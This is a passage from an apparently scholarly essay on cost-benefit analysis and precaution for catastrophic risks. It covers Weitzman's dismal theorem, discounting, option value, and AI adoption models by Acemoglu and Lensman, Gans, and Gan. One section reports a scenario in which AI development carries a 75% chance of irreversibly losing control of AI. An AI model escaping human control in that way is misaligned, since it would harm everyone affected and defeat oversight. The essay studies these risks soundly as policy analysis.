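Jones also assumes that AI will arrive and asks only how much to spend on making it safe, whereas a licensing rule might delay it. In a 2024 paper, Jones found that people might reasonably accept fairly large risks from AI if it also made them live longer. Suppose the licensing rule would delay medicines that would have prevented 30,000 deaths, and the estimated cost of $100 billion leaves those deaths out. Including them would add $300 billion to the cost, and the rule would only break even.

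### When everyone dies together

All these calculations take a price from small, separate risks and apply it to an event that kills everyone at once. In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones, Chevalier (2025) accepts that society should invest significantly in reducing the danger from AI but questions this step. Drivers who paid for airbags and people who stayed home during Covid-19 expected most others to survive. An analyst who uses their choices to price extinction has to assume that losing everyone is exactly as bad as the sum of the individual deaths.

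The assumption is reasonable from each person's point of view. A 1 in 10,000 chance of dying is the same size whether one would die alone or with everybody else, and the licensing rule's $400 billion counts only what 400 million people would each pay for their own safety. The way people die can also affect the price. Shulman and Thornley note that American and British officials have recommended a higher value for preventing deaths from cancer, which tend to be more unpleasant than deaths from accidents. Shulman and Thornley would extend this to deaths from nuclear winter and engineered plagues.

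The sum omits everything people care about besides their own survival. Most parents would pay more to protect their children, and many people would pay to preserve their language or their life's work, which suggests that the true price is higher. Grief counts in the other direction, because extinction, unlike an ordinary death, would leave no one to grieve. Chevalier mentions that the public may regard extinction as less costly than the sum of individual deaths, and that some philosophers doubt it would be bad at all.

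Asteroid defence gives some evidence of what a government will pay to reduce the risk of catastrophe. In 2022 NASA's DART mission changed the path of a harmless asteroid. Chevalier's generous estimate of total American spending on asteroid defence is $3 billion. The chance of an asteroid devastating the United States was about 2.4 in a million per year, and she guesses that the programme halved it. Over ten years, that reduces the risk by 12 in a million, which prevents about 4,000 expected deaths among 340 million people. By these estimates, the government paid about $0.75 million per life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million that she takes as Jones's benchmark.

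The gap is probably smaller than that. Nearly half of Chevalier's 2.4 in a million comes from "city-killer" asteroids that hit the United States, and the calculation treats each of those strikes as killing the entire population. Without them, the implied price rises to about $1.2 million, which is still a sixth of the benchmark and leaves out everyone the programme protects in other countries.

Low spending on asteroid defence doesn't show that people place a low value on avoiding extinction, however. It is better evidence of what governments will do. In a 2023 Pew survey that Chevalier cites, 60% of American adults thought asteroid defence should be NASA's top priority, and only 9% thought NASA shouldn't do it. Voters may be unable to tell whether $300 million a year is enough to spend on a danger of a few in a million. Countries can also let others pay, since deflecting an asteroid protects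 everyone. Chevalier expects this problem to be worse for AI, because a country that ignores the danger can profit from the technology while others pay for safety.

The price fails more clearly when the change in risk is large. Taken literally, the price of killing 400 million people is $4,000 trillion, which is more than a hundred years of their output at American incomes and more than anyone could pay. By the same arithmetic, removing a 10% chance of extinction would be worth $1 million to each person, more than most people have. The licensing rule avoids this problem because the payment is $250 per person.

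Many small precautions can add up to the same difficulty. If people value a 1 in 10,000 cut in their risk of death at $1,000, then fifty measures that each achieve this for $900 a head would all pass on their own. Together they would cost each person $45,000, most of what an average American consumes in a year, and people who had already paid for forty would no longer value the next one at $1,000. The American Economic Association's *Does cost-benefit analysis apply to catastrophic events?* (2015) warns that choosing which of several catastrophes to avert is not simple. An analyst who assesses the threats one at a time could approve a list of precautions that nobody would be willing to pay for as a whole.

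## Where expected-value pricing breaks down

The licensing rule comfortably passes the cost-benefit test, but the example is unusually simple. It has one possible catastrophe with a known probability, and everyone will learn within ten years whether it happens. Real dangers often have a range of bad outcomes with no obvious worst case. They may threaten people who will live centuries from now, and a government usually faces several such dangers at once. Each of these complications can make the standard calculation misleading or impossible.

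### The dismal theorem

Climate change could leave people slightly poorer, much poorer or destitute, so an analyst has to add up the expected losses across these outcomes. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) showed that the sum may have no finite value, a result he called the dismal theorem.

The argument starts with a utility function, which economists use to convert consumption into well-being. A common one is

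**Utility = C^(1−η) ÷ (1−η)**

where C is consumption and η measures how strongly people dislike risk. Weitzman considers 2 a plausible value for η, and utility is then simply −1 ÷ C. If consumption today counts as 1, utility is −1. Halving consumption lowers it to −2, halving it again lowers it to −4, and a fall to a thousandth of today's level lowers it to −1,000. As consumption approaches zero, utility falls without limit.

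Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. If an analyst knows how wide the curve is, extreme outcomes are so rare that the expected loss is finite. But the analyst has to estimate the width from past observations, and a few mild ones could come from a wide curve as well as a narrow one. Averaging over all the possible widths produces the Student-t distribution, which looks much like the bell curve in the middle but has tails that thin out far more slowly.

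As Conte and Kelly (2021) note, a normally distributed quantity lands more than three standard deviations above its mean only 0.13% of the time. If the analyst has estimated the spread from just three observations, the chance rises to about 2.9%. The chance of landing more than ten standard deviations above the mean is less than 1 in 100 billion trillion under the normal distribution, but about 1 in 940 with the estimated spread.

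The theorem holds because the loss grows faster than its probability shrinks. Far out on the three-observation curve, going from ten halvings of consumption to twenty divides the probability by roughly 8 but multiplies the loss by about 1,000. Going from twenty to forty divides the probability by roughly 8 again but multiplies the loss by about a million. Each more extreme range of outcomes therefore adds more to the expected loss than the last, and the total grows without limit.

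More data only postpones the problem. With 100 observations, doubling the distance from 1,000 halvings to 2,000 divides the probability by about 2^100 but multiplies the loss by 2^1,000. Weitzman extends the result to any distribution whose width people have to estimate. In his version, the amount people would give up today for one extra, certain unit of future consumption also becomes infinite.

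An infinite expected loss makes precautions impossible to compare, so it does not justify every precaution. The expected loss is infinite whether the chance of an infinite loss is 10 in 10,000 or 9 in 10,000, so the arithmetic cannot show that the licensing rule is better than doing nothing. Precautions may also carry their own risks of catastrophe, and Weitzman asks how to weigh the dangers of climate change against those of nuclear power or of engineering the climate.

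### Nordhaus on the conditions

William Nordhaus, whose climate models Weitzman was criticising, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem applies much less widely than it seems to, because its conditions don't hold in many uncertain situations. Nordhaus sets out these conditions in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010).

Weitzman's argument requires utility to fall without limit as consumption approaches zero, which Nordhaus thinks is unrealistic. On Weitzman's utility function, people should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of it hitting the Earth is one in a number with a million digits. No society behaves like this, and it's hard to see why one should.

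An infinite result also requires the tail to be fat enough relative to people's aversion to risk (η). Nordhaus tested this on falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Falls of more than half were surprisingly common, at 1.1% of country-years, but the frequency dropped quickly for larger falls. With a tail like that, η would have to be at least 4 for the result to be infinite, which is higher than economists normally observe.

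This is good evidence about wars and depressions but weaker evidence about extinction. Every country in the sample had survivors, and most had neighbours that could trade with them or send aid. Nordhaus also fits the fat tail to consumption itself, while Weitzman's theorem puts it on the logarithm of consumption, an assumption that makes extreme collapses much more likely. The historical record can't show which is right for an event that has never happened.

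Nordhaus's other objection is that the theorem contains no policies. If nothing can stop the very worst asteroids, they make the future look worse without affecting what anyone should do. He suggests a test based on building codes. Planners who allow for the worst earthquake in 100 years might keep houses 100 metres from a fault. They can repeat the analysis for the worst earthquake in 1,000 years, in 10,000 years and so on. They can safely ignore the rest of the tail if the recommended distance soon stops changing, but if it keeps growing, no best policy exists.

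### A cap on the value of civilisation

In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman answers the first of these replies. He agrees that nobody would pay an infinite amount, and that an analyst can easily remove the infinity by limiting utility or cutting off the tail. But he worries that the finite answer then depends on where the analyst sets the limit or cutoff.

His original paper shows how. It assumes a minimum level of consumption below which people die, and sets that minimum using something like the value of a statistical life, but for civilisation as a whole. Call this value λ and measure it in years of consumption per person. With η at 2, the most that people would pay to remove a probability p of the catastrophe is

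**Share of one year's consumption = pλ ÷ (1 + pλ)**

Weitzman works out one case, in which λ is 1,000 and the probability is 0.5%. The same equations give the rest of this table:

| Value of civilisation per person (λ) | Most people would pay to remove a 0.5% risk | Most they would pay for the licensing rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years of consumption | 33% | 1% |
| 1,000 years | 83% | 9% |
| 10,000 years | 98% | 50% |

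The licensing rule passes in every row, because $250 is less than half a percent of what an average American consumes in a year. If the rule cost ten times as much, it would fail in the top row and pass in the other two. The top row uses roughly the price that regulators already put on an individual death. An analyst who uses the bottom row has to believe that civilisation is worth a hundred times as much as the people in it, which studies of wages or smoke alarms cannot confirm or refute.

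For extinction, this cap matters more than the shape of the tail, since nobody can lose more than everything. Once an extra dollar has a maximum value, a thin-tailed danger can sometimes justify more spending than a fat-tailed one, contrary to the usual assumption that fatter tails call for more caution.

Nordhaus and Weitzman disagree less than their exchange suggests. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, finds no universal rule for when to use cost-benefit analysis. Weitzman would keep using it, but asks economists to show policymakers how much its results change under different assumptions about extremes. For the licensing rule, that would mean publishing the whole table instead of one row.

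### Discounting a loss 200 years away

Analysts also convert future losses into today's money. At a discount rate of 3%, they divide a loss by 1.03 for every year until it happens. This makes little difference to the licensing rule, because the deaths it prevents would occur within ten years. Even at 7%, and even if all the deaths came at the end, its $400 billion benefit would shrink to about $200 billion, still twice the cost. Over centuries, though, the choice of rate decides almost everything. Suppose a catastrophe will kill 400 million people 200 years from now, and each life is worth $10 million at that time:

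| Discount rate | Divide the loss by | Loss in today's money |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 52 | $76 trillion |
| 3% | 370 | $11 trillion |
| 7% | 750,000 | $5.3 billion |

At a discount rate of 7%, the deaths of 400 million people 200 years from now count for as much as about 530 deaths today. The 2003 version of Circular A-4 directs American agencies to use rates of 3% and 7%, and the revoked revision used 2%.

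Economists give two main reasons for discounting. People would rather have good things sooner, which economists call pure time preference. Later generations will also probably be richer, so an extra dollar will do less for them. The standard formula adds the two:

**Discount rate = pure time preference + (η × growth rate)**

With 1% for time preference, 1% for growth and η at 2, the discount rate is 3%.

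The argument from growth is reasonable for money, but richer people also pay more to stay alive. At 1% growth, incomes would be about seven times higher in 200 years. If the value of a statistical life rose at the same rate, the effective divisor at a 3% discount rate would drop from 370 to about 50. The argument also depends on continued growth, and a catastrophe could leave later generations poorer than we are.

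Pure time preference is harder to justify when lives are at stake. At 1% a year, a death in 200 years counts for about a seventh of a death today, just because it happens later. One defence is that humanity may not last that long. But if the chance of extinction is 10 in 10,000 per decade, as in the licensing example without the rule, humanity has a 98% chance of surviving the next 200 years, so this defence only justifies counting the later death as about 98% of a death today. The Stern Review, a 2007 report on the economics of climate change, set pure time preference close to zero, and Weitzman notes that its strong conclusions depended on this and on a low value for η. He argues that debates over the discount rate may matter less than the size of the worst outcomes.

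### Rates that decline over time

Nobody knows the right discount rate for the next two centuries, and that uncertainty is a reason to use a lower rate for distant losses. If 2% and 7% are equally likely to be correct, the analyst should average the present values they produce, because those are what the loss might actually be worth. A dollar 200 years away is worth about 1.9 cents today at 2% and almost nothing at 7%, so the average is just under 1 cent. That means dividing the loss by 105, which corresponds to a constant rate of about 2.4%. Averaging the rates instead would give 4.5%, which divides the loss by about 6,700.

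For a loss one year away, the same method gives about 4.4%. The rate is lower for more distant losses because the high-rate possibility contributes less to the average. Farber reports a consensus among researchers in favour of declining rates, as a hedge against future generations being unexpectedly badly off.

Declining discount rates reduce distant losses less sharply, but the analyst must still estimate how large those losses will be. Weisbach (2015), in *Introduction*, describes the many steps needed to price the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide, including forecasting energy policy for hundreds of years. He calls the result "little more than a guess", though agencies still need a number.

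### People who would never be born

Discounting reduces the weight of future people, but it doesn't settle whether people who would never exist should have any weight. If a virus made everyone infertile but did no other harm, everybody now alive would live out a normal life, and then humanity would end. Nobody's risk of death would change, so an analyst who used only the value of a statistical life would put the loss at zero.

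Some philosophers hold that a loss has to be a loss *to* someone, and that people who are never born miss nothing. Critics reply that the same reasoning seems to permit having a child who is certain to live in agony, since that child doesn't exist yet. Defenders answer that the suffering child will exist and have reason to complain, while a happy child who is never born won't. This answer explains the difference, but it still implies that the end of humanity would be no loss to the generations it prevents, which many people find very hard to believe.

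An analyst could avoid the dispute by asking what people alive today would pay for humanity to continue after them. They can at least answer that question, but the value of the whole future would then depend on how much the present generation happens to care about it.

If people who would never be born do count, how much they count depends on the discount rate. A population of 400 million stays constant with about 5 million births a year if people live to 80. At $10 million each, the licensing rule's 1 in 10,000 cut in risk is worth another $5 billion for every future year of births. Added up forever, this comes to about $70 billion at 7%, $170 billion at 3% and $250 billion at 2%. Adding any of these amounts to the $400 billion benefit wouldn't change the result. Without discounting, a million more years of humanity would add $5,000 trillion, and the rule would pass at any cost the country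 could pay. Both results are uncomfortable, because discounting at these rates values all later generations together at less than the present one, while not discounting lets them override everyone alive.

### Two precautions that each pass alone

Even if analysts agreed on tails and discount rates, assessing precautions one at a time would still be a problem, which can arise with only two precautions. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows this with a simple case. Two catastrophes are certain to happen at a known future date, and each will halve consumption. People can avert either one by giving up 35% of consumption both now and at that date. Utility is again −1 ÷ C, summed over the two dates without discounting.

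| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Each measure passes a cost-benefit test when considered alone, but the best choice is to avert only one catastrophe. While the other catastrophe remains a threat, people would give up as much as 40% of consumption to avert either one, and doing so costs only 35%. Paying for the first measure makes people poorer, so a second sacrifice hurts more. Averting the first catastrophe also makes the future less bleak, so an extra dollar will do less good there. The second measure is then worth only 33% of their remaining consumption, which is less than it costs.

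It isn't always right to avert the worst catastrophe first. Martin and Pindyck consider three threats in a model where disasters strike at random and can recur. People would give up 50% of their consumption to avert the first, which would cost 33%, and 37.5% to avert each of the other two, which would cost 20% each. If people could avert only one, they should choose the first. Averting all three would be better than averting the first alone, but the best choice is to avert the two smaller ones and leave the largest unaverted.

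In the model, if averting each threat is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%, people with an η of 2 should stop after averting 17 threats, however many remain. With an η of 4, they should stop after six. The licensing rule costs only about 0.04% of consumption a year, so a legislature can safely judge the rule on its own unless it is considering a great many other precautions.

The ordinary rule works again if people are less averse to risk, with an η of 1, or if both the costs and the benefits affect how fast consumption grows rather than its level. The 2015 model treats catastrophes as lost consumption. *Welfare costs of catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2020) extends it to deaths by converting them into an equivalent fall in consumption.

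Extinction can reverse part of the argument, because averting one threat can make averting another more valuable. Suppose humanity faces two independent threats, each with a 50% chance of killing everyone. With no precautions, the chance of survival is 25%. Averting one threat raises it to 50%, a gain of 25 percentage points, and averting the other raises it to 100%, a gain of 50. The first precaution does less good because the remaining threat is still likely to kill everyone. The costs still add up, so whether to avert both depends on which effect is larger. If each threat has only a 10 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone, averting one barely changes the value of averting the other, and the budget is the main concern.

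### The same problems in strict-sense balancing

A court that uses strict-sense balancing never faces an infinite loss, because Alexy's scale has a top grade. But that grade also caps the value of civilisation at a very low level. A court adopts this cap just by choosing the scale, and may not notice, whereas Weitzman has to state his cap openly, where critics can attack it.

Balancing also has no discount rate, so no judge has to treat 400 million deaths in the distant future as equal to 530 today. But a court still has to decide whether a harm 200 years away is serious, moderate or light. The German judges in *Neubauer* did not say how much less a burden weighs the further away it is in time, or whether people who would never be born count. Another court could give distant harms almost no weight without having to justify a discount rate.

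Courts are even less able than analysts to compare several catastrophes, because they usually see one measure and one claimant at a time. Ten safety rules might each survive review because each imposes a moderate burden to guard against a serious danger, even if the ten together would ruin the industry. A judge could add up the burdens on the claimant, but would rarely hear about the other catastrophes that the same money could have averted. The legislature sets the whole budget and can make that comparison, which is a good reason for courts to defer to it if it has made the comparison.

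## The value of waiting when a step cannot be undone

The calculations so far assume that a government decides once, using what it knows today. Often it can also delay the decision, and it may know more later. Whether the delay does more good than harm depends on what people learn in the meantime and whether they can still act on it.

### Quasi-option value

Suppose a government must decide whether to let companies deploy a new technology that nobody can withdraw afterwards. Deploying it now earns $100 billion at once and, if it is safe, another $900 billion later. There is a 10% chance that it is dangerous, in which case the country loses $2,000 billion instead of earning the $900 billion. Leaving out discounting, the choices compare as follows:

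| Choice | Calculation | Expected value ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 100 + (0.9 × 900) − (0.1 × 2,000) | 710 |
| Wait, learn whether it is safe, then decide | 0.9 × 900 | 810 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then deploy anyway | (0.9 × 900) − (0.1 × 2,000) | 610 |

Waiting forgoes the first $100 billion, so it is worthwhile only if the government learns something. An analyst who ignored learning would compare $710 billion from deploying now with $610 billion from waiting, and would deploy at once. Learning adds $200 billion to the value of waiting because it lets the government avoid a 10% chance of losing $2,000 billion. This $200 billion is the quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

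The idea goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and to the French economist Claude Henry, who published a similar result the same year. They showed that someone who expects to learn more should be slower to take an irreversible step than someone who ignores that prospect. This holds even for those who don't mind risk, like the government in the example, which only compares expected values.

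Waiting can be worthwhile even if the tests are imperfect. If they catch a dangerous technology half the time and never raise a false alarm, waiting is worth $710 billion, the same as deploying now. If they catch it more often, waiting is better. But if early deployment earned more than $200 billion immediately, the government should go ahead even if perfect tests were coming.

### The Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle

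Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, turned this reasoning into a rule for regulators, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Under this rule, regulators who face an irreversible harm of unknown size and likelihood should secure an "option" to prevent it later, which they can do by taking a precaution instead of spending money. Sunstein compares this to buying land with gold under it when mining costs too much. The buyer pays for the chance to mine if costs fall, and may never use it.

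Sunstein's slogan for this attitude is "act, then learn", as opposed to "wait and learn". The slogan can be confusing, because in the example above the cautious government waits. On climate change, acting means cutting emissions, and a country that waits keeps adding carbon dioxide that it can't easily remove. With a new technology, acting usually means deploying it. The principle is to choose whichever course keeps more choices open.

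American law already contains a weaker version of Sunstein's principle. The National Environmental Policy Act makes agencies discuss any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that a project involves, and courts require them to study the environmental effects first. An agency that has done so may still go ahead. Under Sunstein's principle, regulators should also give something up to stay flexible. In the example, the government should pay up to $100 billion for the right to wait and learn, on top of the earnings it gives up. In practice, regulators rarely have the numbers to work out such a limit.

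Precautions can be irreversible too, like the power company's spending on cutting its emissions, and so can delay. Sunstein points out that if a government delays drilling for oil in Alaska by five years, the loss of the oil people would have had in those years is permanent. So it isn't enough for one side of a dispute to show that its loss would be permanent. The $100 billion that the waiting government gives up is also lost permanently, and waiting is the better choice only because the information is worth more.

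The licensing rule looks fairly good by this standard. If its $100 billion cost falls evenly over the ten years, a legislature that changes its mind after two has lost $20 billion and can avoid the other $80 billion. But any medicines the rule delayed would still have come too late for some patients.

### Acemoglu and Lensman's case for slow adoption

In 2023 an open letter called on AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Economists had hardly studied whether slowing down such a promising technology could make sense. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) argue in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* that it can.

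In their model, each sector of the economy can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the sectors that adopted it cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. A sector should switch when

**Extra output this year > chance of a disaster this year × chance of being stuck × loss if stuck**

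In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear, and half of the sectors using it would be trapped. At the start, a sector that switches therefore has about a 0.5% chance per year of getting trapped (20% × 5% × 50%). This chance is small, but a trapped sector then suffers damage of one to five times its output every year.

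If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption should take about 40 years. The equations imply that no sector should switch for roughly the first 18 years, partly because the new technology starts out no better than the old one. By then, the chance that it is disastrous has fallen from 20% to about 9%.

If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. People also lose little by waiting for benefits that grow nearly as fast as the analyst discounts them.

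Companies would adopt a risky new technology faster than is best for society because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or letting the least dangerous sectors adopt it freely while the others wait until a set date.

The exact dates aren't very reliable. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20% by doubling a survey's median estimate of existential risk, to allow for lesser disasters. The case for going slowly also depends on their assumption that people learn about the danger at the same rate regardless of how many sectors use the technology. They defend this assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption.

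### Gans's reply

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and doubts that it works for many of AI's harms. It works for medicines and building materials, which regulators routinely screen before use. But a social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial and then change how people behave once millions use it. Economic Policy's summary of the argument, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, adds misinformation and the replacement of workers to the harms that are hard to assess without real use. If that is right, a government that waits learns nothing and ends up with the $610 billion.

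In Gans's model, the chance of discovering a real danger rises in step with use. If a quarter of the possible users have the technology, a danger shows up a quarter of the time. Adding this assumption to the two-period example gives the following results, if the eventual loss is also proportional to the number of users:

| How people find a danger | Can they withdraw the technology? | Best choice | Expected value ($ billion) |
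|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before deployment | No | Wait, then decide | 810 |
| Only through use | Yes | Deploy everywhere now | 910 |
| Only through use | No | Deploy to three-quarters of users now | 722.5 |

Gans finds the same pattern more generally. When people can withdraw a technology, the need to learn through use is a reason to adopt it faster. When they can't, that need makes regulators more cautious if they would otherwise have approved the technology. Regulators who would otherwise have refused may allow some use to find out more.

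The best trial in this model includes three-quarters of all users only because a small trial reveals so little. If a trial on 1% of users caught nine in ten dangers, it would be worth about $789 billion, nearly as much as perfect testing. Gans (2024) himself recommends small-scale experiments over a pause in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of companies adopting AI, also distinguishes pilots from waiting, since a company that only waits keeps its options open but learns nothing about its own operations.

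The disagreement is therefore mostly about facts, and the answer probably differs from harm to harm. Gans seems right about jobs and education, where the effects depend on how millions of people react. But before a model is released, testers can at least investigate whether it can help someone make a weapon.

Gans mainly considers familiar kinds of harm, and the argument for learning through use fails for extinction. Suppose a dangerous technology causes the whole $2,000 billion loss however few people use it. A trial on 1% of users is then worth $611 billion, less than the $710 billion from deploying everywhere, because the trial can reveal the danger only by causing the disaster. If the loss were above $9,100 billion, the government should not deploy the technology at all without earlier tests. The loss from killing 400 million people, valued at $4,000 trillion, is more than 400 times that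 threshold.

### Using the time to make AI safer

Delay can also help if people use it to reduce the danger. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. One of the group's options for slowing AI companies is to cap the existential risk each may create, for example at 1% a month. Even at 1% a month, the risk compounds to about 26% over 30 months.

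In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a leading AI company could keep to such a cap without a delay long enough for a rival to overtake it. The scenario's figures are the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every mental task, with a 75% chance of irreversibly losing control of AI during that time. The company can take up to 12 months longer without being overtaken, or 30 months in total.

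Without new safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. That would take about 17 months even with all of the company's computing power. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, the company can't respect both the cap and the deadline.

Gan's solution is to do safety research first and then follow the original development path. The company's computing power doubles every six months, so if it starts a year late, it can keep the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half and use the rest for more safety research. One version of this plan cuts the risk from 75% to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

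That is a large improvement for a modest sacrifice, but an 8% risk is still 80 times the risk that the licensing rule addresses. Nobody has measured how much a month of research improves safety. A pause late in development also can't undo the risks that the company has already taken, and models already in use remain dangerous during any pause.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts much more weight on the harm of delay. People now alive will die of age and disease unless something changes, and superintelligence might save many of them. He writes, in a line quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 445*, that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Counting only people who already exist, he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is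 often worth accepting, and that under many assumptions the best plan is to move quickly and pause briefly near the end.

The comparison with surgery is fair for each person, since everybody alive today will die eventually. It is less convincing for humanity as a whole, which has no fatal condition because new people keep being born. So Bostrom's conclusion depends heavily on leaving out future people. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, calls the case for rushing "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

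### Provisional measures and the duty to review them

Courts that apply proportionality can reach a similar result without calculating the value of information. The law often lets a government restrict something provisionally while the evidence is incomplete, as long as it reviews the restriction later. The European Union's general food law of 2002 allows such measures when an assessment finds a possible harm to health but the science remains uncertain. Authorities must keep the measures proportionate and review them within a reasonable time.

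The World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health has a similar rule, which also obliges a government to look for the missing information. This duty matters because waiting without learning was the worst choice in the example. In 1999 the organisation's Appellate Body applied the rule to Japan, which required separate quarantine tests for each variety of certain fruits. It held that a reasonable time for review depends partly on how hard the information is to get. Japan lost because it could have obtained the information fairly easily but had not reviewed its testing requirement after four years.

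A temporary burden is usually lighter than a permanent one, so a court can accept it on weaker evidence. But the government has to justify the burden again as the evidence improves. A ban that was proportionate in its first year may not be in its fifth if nobody has investigated the danger.

The licensing rule shows how much a review can save. Suppose the 10 in 10,000 chance of extinction is an average of two possibilities, a 1 in 10 chance that the true danger is 100 in 10,000 and a 9 in 10 chance that there is none. If two years of research could determine which is true, the legislature would spend $20 billion for certain and the other $80 billion only if the danger proved real. The expected cost would fall from $100 billion to $28 billion, and the public would lose no protection.

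In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) propose something close to a provisional measure, in which a regulator caps how far a company may scale up a technology in each period and adjusts the cap as information arrives, whether from use or from the passage of time. Even a company that knows more than the regulator and cares less about harm to others may choose to go slower than the cap allows. When it does, the public benefits from its caution, so the regulator need not set a minimum speed. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this rule gives the best guaranteed result across all the ways the company might learn and all the preferences they consider. Among rules with that guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace partway through.

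They leave open where the cap should be. They consider the 2023 pause letter premature in hindsight, since more powerful models have not caused significant harm and people have learned a lot from them. But a good outcome is weak evidence that going ahead was the right decision. In the two-period example, the government should wait even though the technology turns out to be safe nine times in ten.

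A later review cannot correct a mistake that kills everyone, so provisionally permitting a dangerous AI model is much riskier than provisionally banning it. Giving both decisions the same review date makes them look equally cautious when they are not.

The review also needs better evidence than the absence of a disaster. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, 20 years without a disaster cut the chance that the technology is disastrous from 20% to about 8%, because a disaster, if one were coming, would probably have appeared by then. In the licensing example, ten years of survival would lower the chance that AI is dangerous only from 10% to 9.9%, because humanity would very probably have survived those years even if AI were dangerous. The legislature would have to rely on research into how an extinction could happen and whether the safety tests would prevent it. If that research is inconclusive,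 the legislature will have to decide at the review knowing little more than it did at the start.

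## Precautionary rules made for catastrophes

If the research is inconclusive, the legislature could use a rule that doesn't require a probability. Lawyers and philosophers have designed several specifically for catastrophes. Most of these rules give the worst outcome more weight than its probability alone would justify, but their designers disagree about how much more.

### Sunstein's three versions

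Sunstein's Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle is about keeping options open, and a companion rule deals with enormous harms. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) gives three reasons for the companion rule. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss. Politicians may delay without good reason when a precaution costs money now and its benefits lie in the distant future. And some dangers are uncertain in Knight's sense, meaning that we can't assign probabilities to them.

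Farber describes three versions of the principle, each stricter than the last:

1. Regulators must take even a highly unlikely catastrophe into account.
2. They should also buy a margin of safety, as people do when they take out insurance. Its size depends on what it costs.
3. They should identify the worst-case scenario and try to eliminate it.

A careful cost-benefit analyst already follows the first version. It is still useful, because an official who rounds small chances of extinction down to zero will see no benefit in the licensing rule, even though the multiplication gives a benefit of $400 billion.

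The second version goes further by allowing a precaution to cost more than its expected benefit, just as homeowners sensibly buy fire insurance that usually costs more than the average payout. If the legislature were willing to pay twice the expected benefit, the licensing rule would pass at any cost up to $800 billion. But the principle does not specify what the multiple should be. Adding a margin would also count risk aversion twice if the analyst's utility function already gives extra weight to heavy losses, as Weitzman's does.

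The third version does not take probability into account. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls this approach generally a "terrible idea" for regulation because it is likely to make people worse off, but lists four situations in which it is attractive. In two of them, cost-benefit analysis may also support eliminating the worst case, either because it is fairly likely or because it is bad enough to justify action even at a tiny probability. The other two involve fat tails, which Weitzman studied, and Knightian uncertainty.

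### Gardiner's conditions for maximin

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with a choice between two gambles. In one, you either receive $100 or get shot. In the other, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you had no idea of the odds, you would be wise to follow maximin and take the second.

Maximin can also be far too cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares an option worth either 7 or 6 with one worth either 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first, which is worth 8 units less in one scenario and 1 unit more in the other.

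Gardiner therefore limits maximin to situations that meet three conditions, which he takes from John Rawls's theory of justice:

1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The people deciding care little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees them.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.

Gardiner argued in 2006 that climate change plausibly meets all three conditions. The climate is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage may be catastrophic, and the cost of stabilising emissions, though large, is manageable for the world economy. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, disputes the claim about cost. He argues that a country that followed maximin on climate change would spend a great deal immediately, and that higher energy prices would probably increase unemployment and poverty.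 *There is no core to precaution* (2009) also challenges Gardiner's claim that the principle matches our intuitions about the central cases. It argues that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation match them better.

Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, so that nobody can demand a ban by inventing a disaster. Hopster notes that other philosophers have the same requirement under different names, including Henry Shue's "anti-paranoia requirement". The requirement is hard to apply, because calling a threat realistic seems to involve a view about its probability, and the principle is meant for cases where nobody has one. The philosopher David Resnik answers that plausibility depends on the quality of the scientific argument, such as whether it is coherent and whether there are precedents. The German judges reasoned similarly in the collider case. But Resnik accepts that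 a threat can be plausible even if we think it is almost impossible, so a well-argued danger with a probability of one in a trillion could trigger the same response as a danger with a probability of one in ten.

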